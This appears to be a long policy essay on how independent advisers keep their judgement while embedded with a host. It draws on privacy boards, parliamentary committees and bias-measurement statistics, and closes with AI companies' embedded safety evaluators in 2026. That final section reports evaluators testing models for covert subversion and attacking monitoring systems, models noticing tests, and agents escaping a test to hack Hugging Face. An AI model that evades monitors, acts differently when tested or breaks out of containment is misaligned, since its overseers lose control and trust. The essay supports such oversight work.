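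The board's vice-chairman, Alan Raul, defended its place inside the president's office. He told the hearing that being there gave members extremely candid access to officials, and that an outside board would second-guess policies without understanding the alternatives. Congress moved the board out anyway. Its members and staff kept high-level clearances, and in 2023 it published nearly 300 pages on Section 702, with secret annexes. A majority recommended that officials get a court's approval before reading Americans' communications, although President Biden's administration opposed the idea, as the reporter Eric Tucker wrote. The board does not seem to have lost access to documents when it became independent. Officials may have become more guarded in conversation, but nobody has measured that.

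Even a right to publish can fail if the host controls the date. The British committee must send each report to the prime minister before publishing it, and the law sets no deadline for a reply. In October 2019 it sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in British politics. He had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved for an election a few weeks later, and it appeared in July 2020. The government said it was following the usual process, while the committee's chairman said the agencies had already approved the text. If the law had set a fixed deadline and treated silence after it as consent, this disagreement would not have mattered.

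### Limits on redaction

The committee prints three asterisks wherever it has removed text, and otherwise publishes the report as it was sent to the prime minister. This is much better than rewriting a report so that the gaps don't show, but readers still can't tell whether the missing text was a detail or the main reason for a conclusion.

Suppose Hale writes that the depot's tanks passed four of their six fire tests, and that both failures involved the tanks nearest the school. The ministry removes the second half of the sentence because it would tell a saboteur where to strike. That is a good reason, but readers now learn only that the tanks passed four of six tests, and not that the school faces the worst of the danger.

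Hale needs to warn them without revealing what is missing. She and the ministry could agree on three sentences at the start, and she would choose one to print at the front of the report:

- The redactions do not affect what a reader can judge.
- The redactions hide some of the reasons for the conclusions.
- The redactions make the depot look safer than the panel believes it is.

A saboteur who read the third sentence would learn that something was wrong, but not what or where. The ministry should have no power to remove or change the sentence she chooses.

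A dispute in 2026 showed why the categories for redaction need to be complete. In February the House of Commons demanded the government's papers on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to the United States. Papers whose release might harm national security or international relations went to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The committee and the government then disagreed about who had the final say on publication. According to the committee's *Press Notice* (2026) of 26 February, officials confirmed in writing that nobody in government could overrule a committee decision to publish.

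The first time the committee used its new authority, it ordered a redaction that the government had proposed, as it announced in its *Press Notice* (2026) of 11 March. This may reassure hosts who fear that an outsider with the final decision on publication will publish recklessly.

By May the committee had ruled on 337 documents. It then complained that the government was also removing material for other reasons, such as protecting personal data, and was doing so "far too broadly". The government had also withheld a file produced by the officials who vetted Mandelson, which was private but also likely to be embarrassing. Paul reports in *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog* that these officials had recommended against giving him the clearance he needed, and that the Foreign Office had given it to him anyway.

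Nation.Cymru's *Ministers accused of putting ‘obstacles’ in way of truth over Mandelson files* (2026) reports the government's case, made by the minister Darren Jones. He said that people would stop answering vetting questions honestly if the government might publish their answers. He also saw no public interest in publishing junior officials' names and telephone numbers, and promised to publish the method behind the redactions. In the Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Lord Mandelson*, a committee member conceded part of this case. The member said the committee understood why the government had withheld the vetting files, but that the government still had to justify its other redactions.

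Both sides had a point, and better terms could have satisfied both. The Commons motion named two grounds for redaction, so when the government also wanted to redact personal data, nobody had agreed who would supervise it. If the motion had included personal data, the Intelligence and Security Committee could have protected junior officials while checking that the government wasn't using privacy to hide mistakes. Emily Thornberry, who chairs another parliamentary committee, suggested that the Intelligence and Security Committee read the vetting file. That would have let someone outside the government examine the decision without publishing Mandelson's answers.

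The terms should also cover papers that become available later. In November 2026, the senior official at the Cabinet Office wrote to the committee that the police had cleared more of the Mandelson papers for release and that the committee might need to review some of them (Little, 2026).

### Dissent and a second recipient

The privacy board must report its members' minority views to Congress along with its conclusions. Its 2023 report on Section 702 contained 19 recommendations from the majority and seven from two dissenting members. According to the brief by members of Congress, lawmakers wholly or partly adopted six of the majority's recommendations and four of the minority's in 2024. Congress may have had other reasons for adopting them, and the members who wrote the brief wanted to show that the board was useful, but the dissent clearly reached people who could act on it. The dissent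 included proposals for wider use of the data, so a right to dissent can also protect members who think their colleagues are too hard on the host.

The terms should guarantee dissent and criticism a place in the report itself. In 2007 the privacy board's members agreed that the FBI had misused national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. After what Davis called great resistance, the criticism went into the covering letter instead of the report. Raul thought the criticism was more prominent in the letter, but anyone who later read the report alone would have missed it.

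The second recipient should get the full text, including the secret parts, on the same day as the host. Otherwise the host can negotiate changes before anyone else knows what the adviser wrote. The recipient needs staff with clearances and must not depend on the host for its budget or appointments. A company's board is a weak choice because it shares the company's interest in a favourable report. A regulator is better. For a government host, a legislative committee can fill this role.

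### Review of what advisers write later

Many former American officials must submit their books and articles to the government before publication. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not argue in court that the book contained classified information. In 1980 the Supreme Court still let the government take everything he had earned from the book, because he had broken his promise to submit it.

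John Bolton, one of Trump's national security advisers, submitted his memoir for government review in December 2019. After four months of changes, the career official in charge of the review concluded that no classified information remained. The White House then started a second review under a political appointee without telling Bolton, who published the book in June 2020 without final approval. A judge refused to block it because copies were already in circulation, though he thought Bolton had probably revealed secrets. The Justice Department dropped its case against him a year later.

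The judge's view supports the government's claim that authors are bad at telling what is safe to publish. But a host that can restart a review whenever it likes can also delay a critic's work until after an election. A fair clause would cover only writing that draws on restricted information, and let the host object only on agreed grounds. It would also set a deadline for the review and send disputes to someone outside the host. Advisers can also protect themselves by keeping a dated file of what they knew from public sources before they got access. The host would then find it harder to argue that they learned it from the secret papers.

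### Leaving in public

President George W. Bush never had to explain why he let Brent Scowcroft's appointment run out. But Davis resigned publicly and gave Congress a first-hand account of how the White House had edited a report. The House of Representatives had voted to make the privacy board independent months before he left, so his resignation did not start that reform. However, a House report on the legislation cited concern about the editing, and Congress finished rewriting the law that summer.

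Because people may leave for private reasons, such as illness, a short notice can offer a few standard reasons: the term ended, the adviser left for personal reasons, the adviser disagreed about the work, or the host ended the access. The adviser and the host should each choose one, so that readers can see whether their accounts differ. If a review stops early, the notice should also name the review's subject and what remains unfinished, as the British committee did with its inquiry into detainees.

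### What the host can reasonably ask for

A host that accepts all nine strong clauses still needs protection against leaks, people who would misuse what they read, and its own staff becoming less candid. It can get most of this protection without controlling the advisers' conclusions.

| The host's worry | Protection that costs little independence | Protection that costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser leaks | Immediate suspension, which an outsider must confirm within days | A right to end access without giving a reason |
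| A reader misuses the report | Removing details that would help an attacker | Approving the whole report |
| Staff stop speaking frankly | Keeping names and interview notes confidential | Choosing whom the adviser meets, or sitting in |

Few hosts will accept all of these terms. An adviser who has to compromise should hold out for the publication deadline, the second recipient and the departure notice, because these terms let outsiders find out if the host breaks its other promises. Advisers can more safely give up choosing the exact publication date or printing technical annexes that only the regulator needs.

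### Model terms

These terms would suit Hale's panel. "We" means the ministry. The arbiter is a retired judge with a security clearance, whom the regulator appoints.

1. You serve for five years, and we cannot reappoint you. If we end your term early, an independent fund pays you for the rest of it.
2. We can suspend your access at once if we suspect that you have leaked or misused information. It resumes after 14 days unless the arbiter agrees with us. Criticism is never a ground for ending it. Withdrawing your clearance counts as ending your access.
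3. You choose your questions about the depot's safety. You can see a full list of our documents on the subject, read the ones you choose and interview staff in private. You must not identify those staff.
4. You send each report to us and to the regulator on the same day. We have 30 days to correct facts and request redactions. You can then publish, even if we have not replied.
5. We can redact only details that would help an attacker, intelligence sources, personal data and contractors' trade secrets. The report shows where we removed text. The arbiter settles disputes within 14 days, and you wait for that decision before publishing the disputed passages.
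6. You print one of the three agreed sentences about the effect of the redactions, and we cannot change it.
7. Any member can add a signed dissent. If the panel has fewer than three members, nobody publishes in its name.
8. After you leave, you send us only writing that uses restricted information. The same grounds, deadlines and arbiter apply.
9. When a member leaves or a review stops, we and the member each publish a reason within 14 days. The regulator receives any unfinished drafts.

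## Testing whether advisers' judgement has shifted

Good terms protect members who want to object, but they don't help when members see nothing to object to because their standards have slipped. To detect that, a panel needs a record of what its members thought before they had access, because it can't rely on their memories.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, the students read a one-sided article on it, gave their opinion again and tried to recall their first answer. Their recollections leaned towards their current opinions. These students had changed their minds because of something they read, so misremembering an old opinion does not necessarily mean that an adviser's judgement has drifted. But an adviser's claim to have always held a view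 is very weak evidence without a document recording the earlier opinion.

### What to record, and when

Before Ruth Hale reads any of the ministry's files, she should privately record three things and send them to someone outside the ministry.

**Ratings of fixed cases.** Hale reads 20 cases, each describing a hazard in a paragraph, and rates each hazard from 1 (intolerable) to 10 (entirely acceptable). She also says whether she would sign a report that let it continue. One case might be a fuel store 200 metres from a school. Each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire that reaches the playground, and moving the store would cost £15 million.

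Asking Hale every year how independent she feels would be simpler, but her answers would be hard to interpret. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a study, reported in 1979, in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less so, although they said in interviews that it had helped. The researchers suspected that the course had changed the standard by which people judged themselves. Hale might likewise feel less independent in her third year only because she has learned to notice pressure.

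The panel uses a fixed case to measure whether an adviser's standard has changed. In the clinical examinations analysed in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, examiners scored the same recorded performances 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they saw them late in the sequence than when they saw them early. The recordings were the same, so the examiners must have become harsher. This is a reason to check whether advisers have become either harsher or more lenient.

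A new rating can still mean several things. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, distinguish changes in people's internal standards, in their values, and in how they define what they are rating. If Hale's standards have changed, she might rate a hazard 6 that she used to rate 4, but still refuse to sign the report. She might instead care less about the school than she did, or now take "acceptable" to mean "within the ministry's rules". Her decisions about signing help to identify a change in standards, and a sentence of explanation beside each rating helps to identify a change in definition.

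**Forecasts on checkable questions** should cover matters on which the ministry would prefer one answer, such as whether it will finish a promised repair by June. Suppose Hale gives 20 such promises an 80% chance each. If she is right about the odds, about 16 will be kept, and there is less than a 1% chance that 10 or fewer will be. Ten would therefore be good evidence that she trusts the ministry too much, but 13 would not, since bad luck alone would produce a score that low about one time in eleven. Unlike ratings, forecasts can be checked against events to see whether a change of mind was an improvement. If access has taught Hale something, her forecasts should get more accurate as they change.

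People are bad at predicting which findings would make them object publicly or resign. *To defy or not to defy* (2012) describes an experiment at a Dutch university that asked 149 students to write an enthusiastic recommendation of a study they had reason to think would harm its participants. Of these students, 76.5% complied and only 9.4% reported the experimenter to a research committee. Of another 138 students, who only imagined the situation, 64.5% said they would report it. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) cites surveys of real workplaces where reporting was more common, but still below half. Among people who saw wrongdoing, 26% reported it at a military base and 39% in the Australian public sector.

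If the ministry does something on Hale's list and she stays on, her values may not have changed; she may have overestimated her courage when she wrote the list. Asking her to write the list again each year, without looking at the old one, is more informative. If "any tank that fails a fire test" has become "several tanks that fail", her threshold has moved, whether or not she would have acted on it.

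The panel should repeat all three exercises about three months after access begins and then every year. The early round matters because standards can fall quickly. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to classify the behaviour of families on video. The students' accuracy fell by an average of 16% as soon as training ended and the supposedly real work began, then stayed fairly level. The parallel with advisers is loose, because the students became less accurate rather than more favourable to anybody. But a panel that waited a year for its second round could not tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

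### Separating learning from drift

Suppose Hale's rating of the depot rises from 2 to 6 in her first year. She has also read fire tests that few outsiders have seen, so the rise alone doesn't prove that access has bent her judgement. A panel can investigate in five ways, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others.

The easiest test is to include cases to which the secret material is irrelevant. Epidemiologists use the same idea, which they call negative controls. To check whether a drug study is biased, they look at an outcome that the drug cannot affect. If the drug still appears to affect it, something else is distorting the results. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the treatment must have no causal effect on a good control, and the control must be susceptible to the same bias as the outcome being studied.

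The second condition is easy to overlook. The ministry's files have no bearing on a case about a footbridge in another country, but Hale also has no reason to be lenient about it, so her rating would stay the same even if her judgement had shifted badly. A case about one of the ministry's own sites, with every relevant fact and probability stated, meets both conditions. The fire tests can change how likely she thinks a fire is, but not whether she thinks a stated one-in-a-thousand chance is tolerable beside a school. Even these cases can mislead, because, as *Negative controls* warns, two opposite biases can cancel out and give a reassuring result, and something that doesn't affect the main question can distort a control. For example, Hale might rate a site more leniently because she had learned from a file that the ministry makes repairs faster than the case implies.

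A matched group without access shows how the members' judgement would have changed anyway. The people in it need to resemble the members in profession, experience and initial opinions. If a refinery explosion makes every engineer in the country more cautious, it will hide a panel's drift towards leniency, but comparing the panel with the matched group can reveal the drift because engineers in both will have been affected by the explosion. On questions that the files could inform, though, the comparison can't separate learning from drift, because access can lead to both.

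If advisers join at different times, those who have been chosen but have not yet started can serve as a comparison group. For example, if one of five seats falls vacant every year, the ministry can name each new member a year early, and that person can rate the cases twice before seeing any files. If access causes drift, it should begin when each member joins, whatever the calendar year. Because the ministry picked both the waiting and the serving members, differences between them are less likely to reflect selection. The method is slow, since such a panel produces only one new before-and-after comparison a year.

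A one-time reviewer reads the same material but will not work with the host again. This reviewer should rate the depot before opening the files and again afterwards, without knowing what the panel concluded. *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, used a similar check. A second examiner re-coded ten randomly chosen videos without seeing the first examiner's results, and the comparison revealed that one observer's way of classifying brushing movements had drifted. If a reviewer's rating shifts as far as Hale's did, the files probably justify Hale's change of mind. But newcomers may be too impressed by secret documents, so two or three reviewers are better than one, and someone other than the ministry should choose them.

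Finally, members should rate the cases again after they leave. If Hale's ratings become harsher once the ministry can no longer take anything from her, she was probably holding back. The timing also matters. In Johns's survey of Australian personnel managers, *Human Resource Practitioners’ Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, 87.5% of those who answered the question said their organisation interviewed leavers on their last day. About nine in ten thought leavers were at least somewhat honest, but Johns also cites scholars who believe that most people keep their real reasons for leaving to themselves. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, cites studies in which leavers revealed more at a second meeting one or two months after departure. Hale should therefore rate the cases when she leaves and again a few months later. If her ratings stay lenient, the cause will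 be unclear, because learning, lasting drift and loyalty to old colleagues would all have that effect.

Put together, the comparisons might give results like these for Hale's panel.

| Average rise in rating after a year | Cases the files could inform | Cases with all the facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| Members with access | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Matched group without access | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One-time reviewers, before and after reading | 2.0 | 0 |

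Something outside the panel raised everyone's ratings by 0.2. The members' ratings rose by a further 0.8 on cases where the files were irrelevant, which looks like drift. Where the files were relevant, the reviewers' rise of 2.0 is a reasonable estimate of what there was to learn, and it leaves the same 0.8 of the members' rise unexplained. Real results would rarely fit so neatly, and a test on a panel of ordinary size could easily miss a shift of 0.8.

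### How large a shift a small panel can detect

Suppose a panel has 12 members, and each rates a single case before access and again a year later. Some go up and some go down, and the standard deviation of their changes, a measure of how widely they are spread, is 1.5 points. The standard error, which is the typical error in the panel's average change, is then

1.5/√12 = 0.43.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power). With 12 people, the true average shift has to be about 1.3 points, or 3.1 standard errors, for a test to meet that standard. A test with this panel would miss an average drift of one point, such as every member moving from a 5 to a 6, more than four times in ten.

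Adding 12 people without access makes the comparison fairer but less precise, since their average is uncertain too. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 1.5 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or 0.61. The smallest shift the panel can reliably detect rises to about 1.8 points.

Few panels can recruit many more members, so they have to measure each one better. How much this helps depends on why members' changes vary. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 2.25 here. Suppose 1.5 of that comes from chance differences in how a member reads a particular case, 0.5 from the member's mood on the day, and 0.25 from real differences in how far members have moved. If each member rates *k* cases at each of *s* sittings before access and *s* sittings after it, the variance falls to

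0.25 + 0.5/*s* + 1.5/(*ks*).

| Design with 12 members | Smallest reliable finding, panel alone | With 12 people for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case, one sitting before and one after | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 cases, one sitting before and one after | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 cases, two sittings before and two after | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 20 cases, four sittings before and four after | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The first 20 cases help a great deal, but 20 more at the same sitting would hardly help, because a member who is in a bad mood for one case is in a bad mood for all of them. A second sitting a fortnight later would help more. McKenzie (2012) makes the same argument about economic experiments in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, where several measurements at short intervals average out the noise in a figure such as a small firm's profits. The gains are easy to overstate, however. According to seanlewis08's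 blog post *McKenzie Told You to Add More Survey Rounds*, later work found errors in the gains that McKenzie's formula predicts for long series, because the formula assumes that any two rounds are equally closely related.

A panel with a comparison group can also detect smaller shifts from the same data. It can use each person's first score to predict the second, rather than subtracting one from the other, and test whether members with access differ from the prediction. A World Bank blog post recommends this method when people's scores are only weakly correlated between rounds. If the correlation is 0.5, the method removes a quarter of the variance and reduces the smallest detectable shift by about 13%.

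Even with unlimited cases and sittings, testing the 12 members in this example could not reliably detect an average shift of less than about 0.4 points, or 0.6 with the comparison group. Many real groups are smaller. For Hale's panel of five, the shift would have to be 2.5 points to be detected with one case and one sitting on each side, and about 1.2 with 20 cases and two sittings. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models, planned a team of six for a four-month assessment inside OpenAI. With six people rating one case, the test could detect only a shift of more than two points, and the team would leave before a yearly round took place.

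Small panels can solve part of this problem by sharing cases. Four panels of 12 that used the same 20 cases, with two sittings on each side, could together detect a shift of about 0.3 points. They would learn whether access tends to change advisers, but not which panel had changed most.

A panel must also not treat a failure to find a shift as proof that none occurred. If 12 members rate one case and their average rating rises by 0.4, the plausible range for the true shift runs from about −0.6 to 1.4, which includes both a slight hardening and a serious drift. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as a null result. Hale's panel might agree to report "no important shift" only if the whole plausible range lies within one point of zero, and otherwise to call the test inconclusive.

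### Signs in the records

Most existing bodies never recorded their advisers' initial judgements. Anyone who wants to assess these bodies, or METR's published reviews of AI companies, has to work from documents. Five patterns in those documents are worth looking for, although honest advisers can produce each of them.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Private reports are harsher than public ones | The harsh passages depend on secrets | A cleared outsider removes the secret facts from both versions and compares what is left |
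| Members accept redactions without challenge | The redactions were all justified | An outsider reviews a random sample, mixed with some that members did challenge |
| Criticism arrives late or disappears | The host fixed the problem, or the evidence turned out to be weak | A dated log shows whether a repair or new evidence came before the criticism was dropped |
| Recommendations shrink to what the host will accept | Members learned what was practical | Members write down what they would recommend if the host had to comply, before discussing it with the host |
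| Members take jobs with the host | Few other employers need their skills | Compare their reports before and after the first contact about a job, and with colleagues' reports from the same period |

Redactions are the hardest of these to judge from outside. A person with experience of AI companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. An evaluator who accepts such a redaction may be protecting a real trade secret, but readers still lose information they need to judge the risk. The outsider in the table should therefore ask whether the panel could have protected the secret with a smaller cut. If the outsider would have challenged one redaction in 20, the members were probably being reasonable, but if the outsider would have challenged eight, they had stopped checking.

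Delay is easier to measure. Suppose Hale's panel publishes favourable findings an average of 30 days after a member first writes them down, and unfavourable ones after an average of 90. Bad news may need more checking, so the log should record what happened in the extra 60 days. The delay would be justified if the panel spent that time on interviews and repeated calculations, but not if it spent it in a series of meetings with the ministry about wording.

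If the share of recommendations that the ministry accepts rises from 50% to 90%, the panel may have become timid or the ministry may have become more willing to act. Hale's private list of what she would recommend if the ministry had to comply can distinguish the two. If she still lists moving the two tanks nearest the school, but the panel recommends only new signs in its report, the panel is holding back. If the list has shrunk along with the report, either she has learned that moving the tanks is unnecessary or her judgement has drifted, and the panel needs the comparisons with outsiders to find out which.

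### Gaming the test

A member who expects to be tested can give lenient ratings at the start to hide a later shift towards leniency. To check for this, the record-holder can compare the first ratings with what the member published before the appointment. It also helps to collect the first ratings after the host has chosen its members but before it grants them access, because they no longer need to impress anyone at that point.

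Members could also keep copies of their answers and repeat them. To prevent this, half the cases in each round should be new versions, with different place names and slightly different numbers. The record-holder should decide at random which member gets which version first, so that if one version is harsher, the difference isn't mistaken for a shift in judgement.

People may also behave better when they know that someone is checking. Taplin and Reid told some observers which days' work would be checked, and those observers were more accurate on those days than just before or after. They warned another group that someone would later check a random fifth of its work, but that group's accuracy still fell. A panel could learn more by slipping a few disguised old cases into its ordinary papers, provided members have agreed in advance that this may happen.

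Colleagues may influence one another's answers without planning to cheat. *Observer reliability as a function of circumstances of assessment*, Behaviorist Book Club's summary of a 1977 experiment, advises supervising observers and comparing people from separate pairs, because agreement within a pair can make observers look more reliable than they are. Hale and her colleagues should answer alone, and the record-holder should compare their answers with outsiders' answers as well as with each other's.

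The host could also cheat by suggesting cases that resemble its safest sites, or by removing strict members before their second round. To prevent this, the record-holder should choose the cases and ask everyone who leaves early to complete a final round. The main result should be the average of each member's change between rounds, because the panel's overall average would become more lenient when a strict member left, even if nobody had changed their mind.

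### Who should hold the records

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control by a developer over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the independence of the assessment, or people's belief in it. The same applies to a ministry. A ministry that could read the members' first ratings would know which of them were likely to cause trouble, and it could use their lists of reasons to resign to judge how far it could go before they resigned.

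The records should go to someone whom the host neither pays nor appoints, such as a university statistician working for the regulator. Anything members write before they get access contains no secrets, so this person needs no clearance to hold it. Later answers about the depot might reveal what the fire tests found, so they should go to the cleared arbiter named in the panel's terms.

The record-holder should publish how many members took part, the average change and its plausible range, but no individual scores. On a small panel, even an average can reveal one member's score. If five members average 6.0, and the four who remain after a resignation average 6.5 with unchanged ratings, anyone can work out that the departing member scored 4.0. Hale's panel should therefore publish its results only every few years, or pool them with other panels' results.

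Nobody should use a member's score to decide on pay, dismissal or another appointment, because a member who could lose their seat for changing their ratings would have good reason to ignore the fire tests.

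## What AI companies have let outside evaluators see, and on what terms

An outside evaluator at an AI company has fewer independent sources than an engineer on a depot safety panel. The engineer can learn from other depots, because fuel tanks burn in much the same way everywhere, but an unreleased model exists only on computers its developer controls. For years, most evaluators saw little more than a model that was about to go on sale. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began letting a few evaluators work inside their companies.

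### What an evaluator needs to see

Even a narrow safety question can take a lot of evidence to answer. Apollo Research is assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, which OpenAI calls subversion. According to the announcements that thezvi quotes, Apollo will test four claims, each of which needs different material.

Apollo needs training records to check that training did not reward subversion. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If cheating scored well, the model may have learned to cheat. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, can help an evaluator see when a behaviour first appeared.

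Apollo needs access to models, including unreleased ones, and enough computing power to check that they don't attempt subversion even when testers try hard to provoke it. Such tests are becoming harder to trust. Jefferson Public Radio's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that models are now so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them without the models noticing.

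Records of real work partly make up for that. Apollo needs these records to check whether models have ever attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. It needs the records that OpenAI's monitoring system passed as harmless as well as those it flagged. If one in every 1,000 unflagged records showed misconduct, an evaluator would have to read about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding one that did.

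The remaining claim is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. To test this, an evaluator needs to know how the monitoring system works and be free to try to evade it.

Evaluators also need to talk to staff, because they can't ask for a log they don't know exists. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said employees help outsiders find their blind spots, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

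Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping such material from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are sound, but commercially sensitive details can also help outsiders judge risk. For example, the amount of computing power used in a training run would interest a rival, but it would also suggest how capable, and so how risky, the model might be.

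### From short tests to work inside the company

OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. It arranged outside tests of GPT-5's skill at hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and acting for long periods without help.

Tests before release are often rushed. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for evaluations and states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

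The nonprofit METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release. A test just before the launch would then come too late, even if evaluators had more time for it. To judge that earlier danger, evaluators have to look at how a company trains, uses and monitors its models internally.

METR's early work of this sort came with tight conditions. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked METR to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. It disclosed that OpenAI had provided guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and that a non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its public summary for "review and approval".

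In March 2026, according to METR, one of its employees finished three weeks of attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thanked the four companies for giving it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had received before.

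From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers could not have known whether anything had been removed.

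That July, OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated, planning to spend two days at OpenAI but eventually spending six over three visits. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stayed only the planned two days, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete set.

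### The promises of September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. As a first step, he promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. He said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too.

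Anthropic named its first partner six days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the consulting firm Accenture would send staff from Faculty, its specialist AI business, to evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that an evaluator should not belong to an AI company, answer to one, do other significant business with one, or take any payment that depends on its findings. The signatories, who later numbered more than 200, also wanted evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation.

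OpenAI published its own position on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counts four areas for assessment and seven principles. OpenAI wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing. Assessors would disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and would control their findings. A company could protect sensitive information and would have time to fix problems before publication. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a company broke its own safety rules, because readers gain nothing by waiting.

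Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia met President Trump on 29 September and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but left open how the reviews should work, who should pay for them and what evaluators should see. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding".

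### Negotiations and dismissals

In negotiations, the companies offered less than they had promised publicly. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Three days later, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some of the evaluators.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports, that it redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

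To stop leaks, the negotiators also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working for its rivals. Such a ban would protect trade secrets, but it could leave an evaluator dependent on a single company, like the FDA advisers whose only ties were to a drug's maker. Anthropic's arrangement with METR avoids some of this problem by separating people within METR. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

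In October, CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson described as "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

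Both sides could be partly right, since the employees may have told evaluators something useful that OpenAI's rules forbade them to share. The question would then be whether the rules were reasonable, which outsiders can't judge without knowing what the employees shared. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He has a grievance against OpenAI, so his account is weak evidence of how employees felt in general. But even an employee who had only read about the dismissals would have some reason to be careful around an evaluator.

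### The terms side by side

In a proposal published on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work in its offices. According to CNA, they have company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

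Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it.

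OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Besides Apollo and METR, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit research group that is checking the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests, and Goodfire, a laboratory that studies what happens inside models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols on matters such as dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication.

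| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic pays Accenture; unclear for SecureBio | Unclear | METR says it takes no money from AI companies; unclear for the others |
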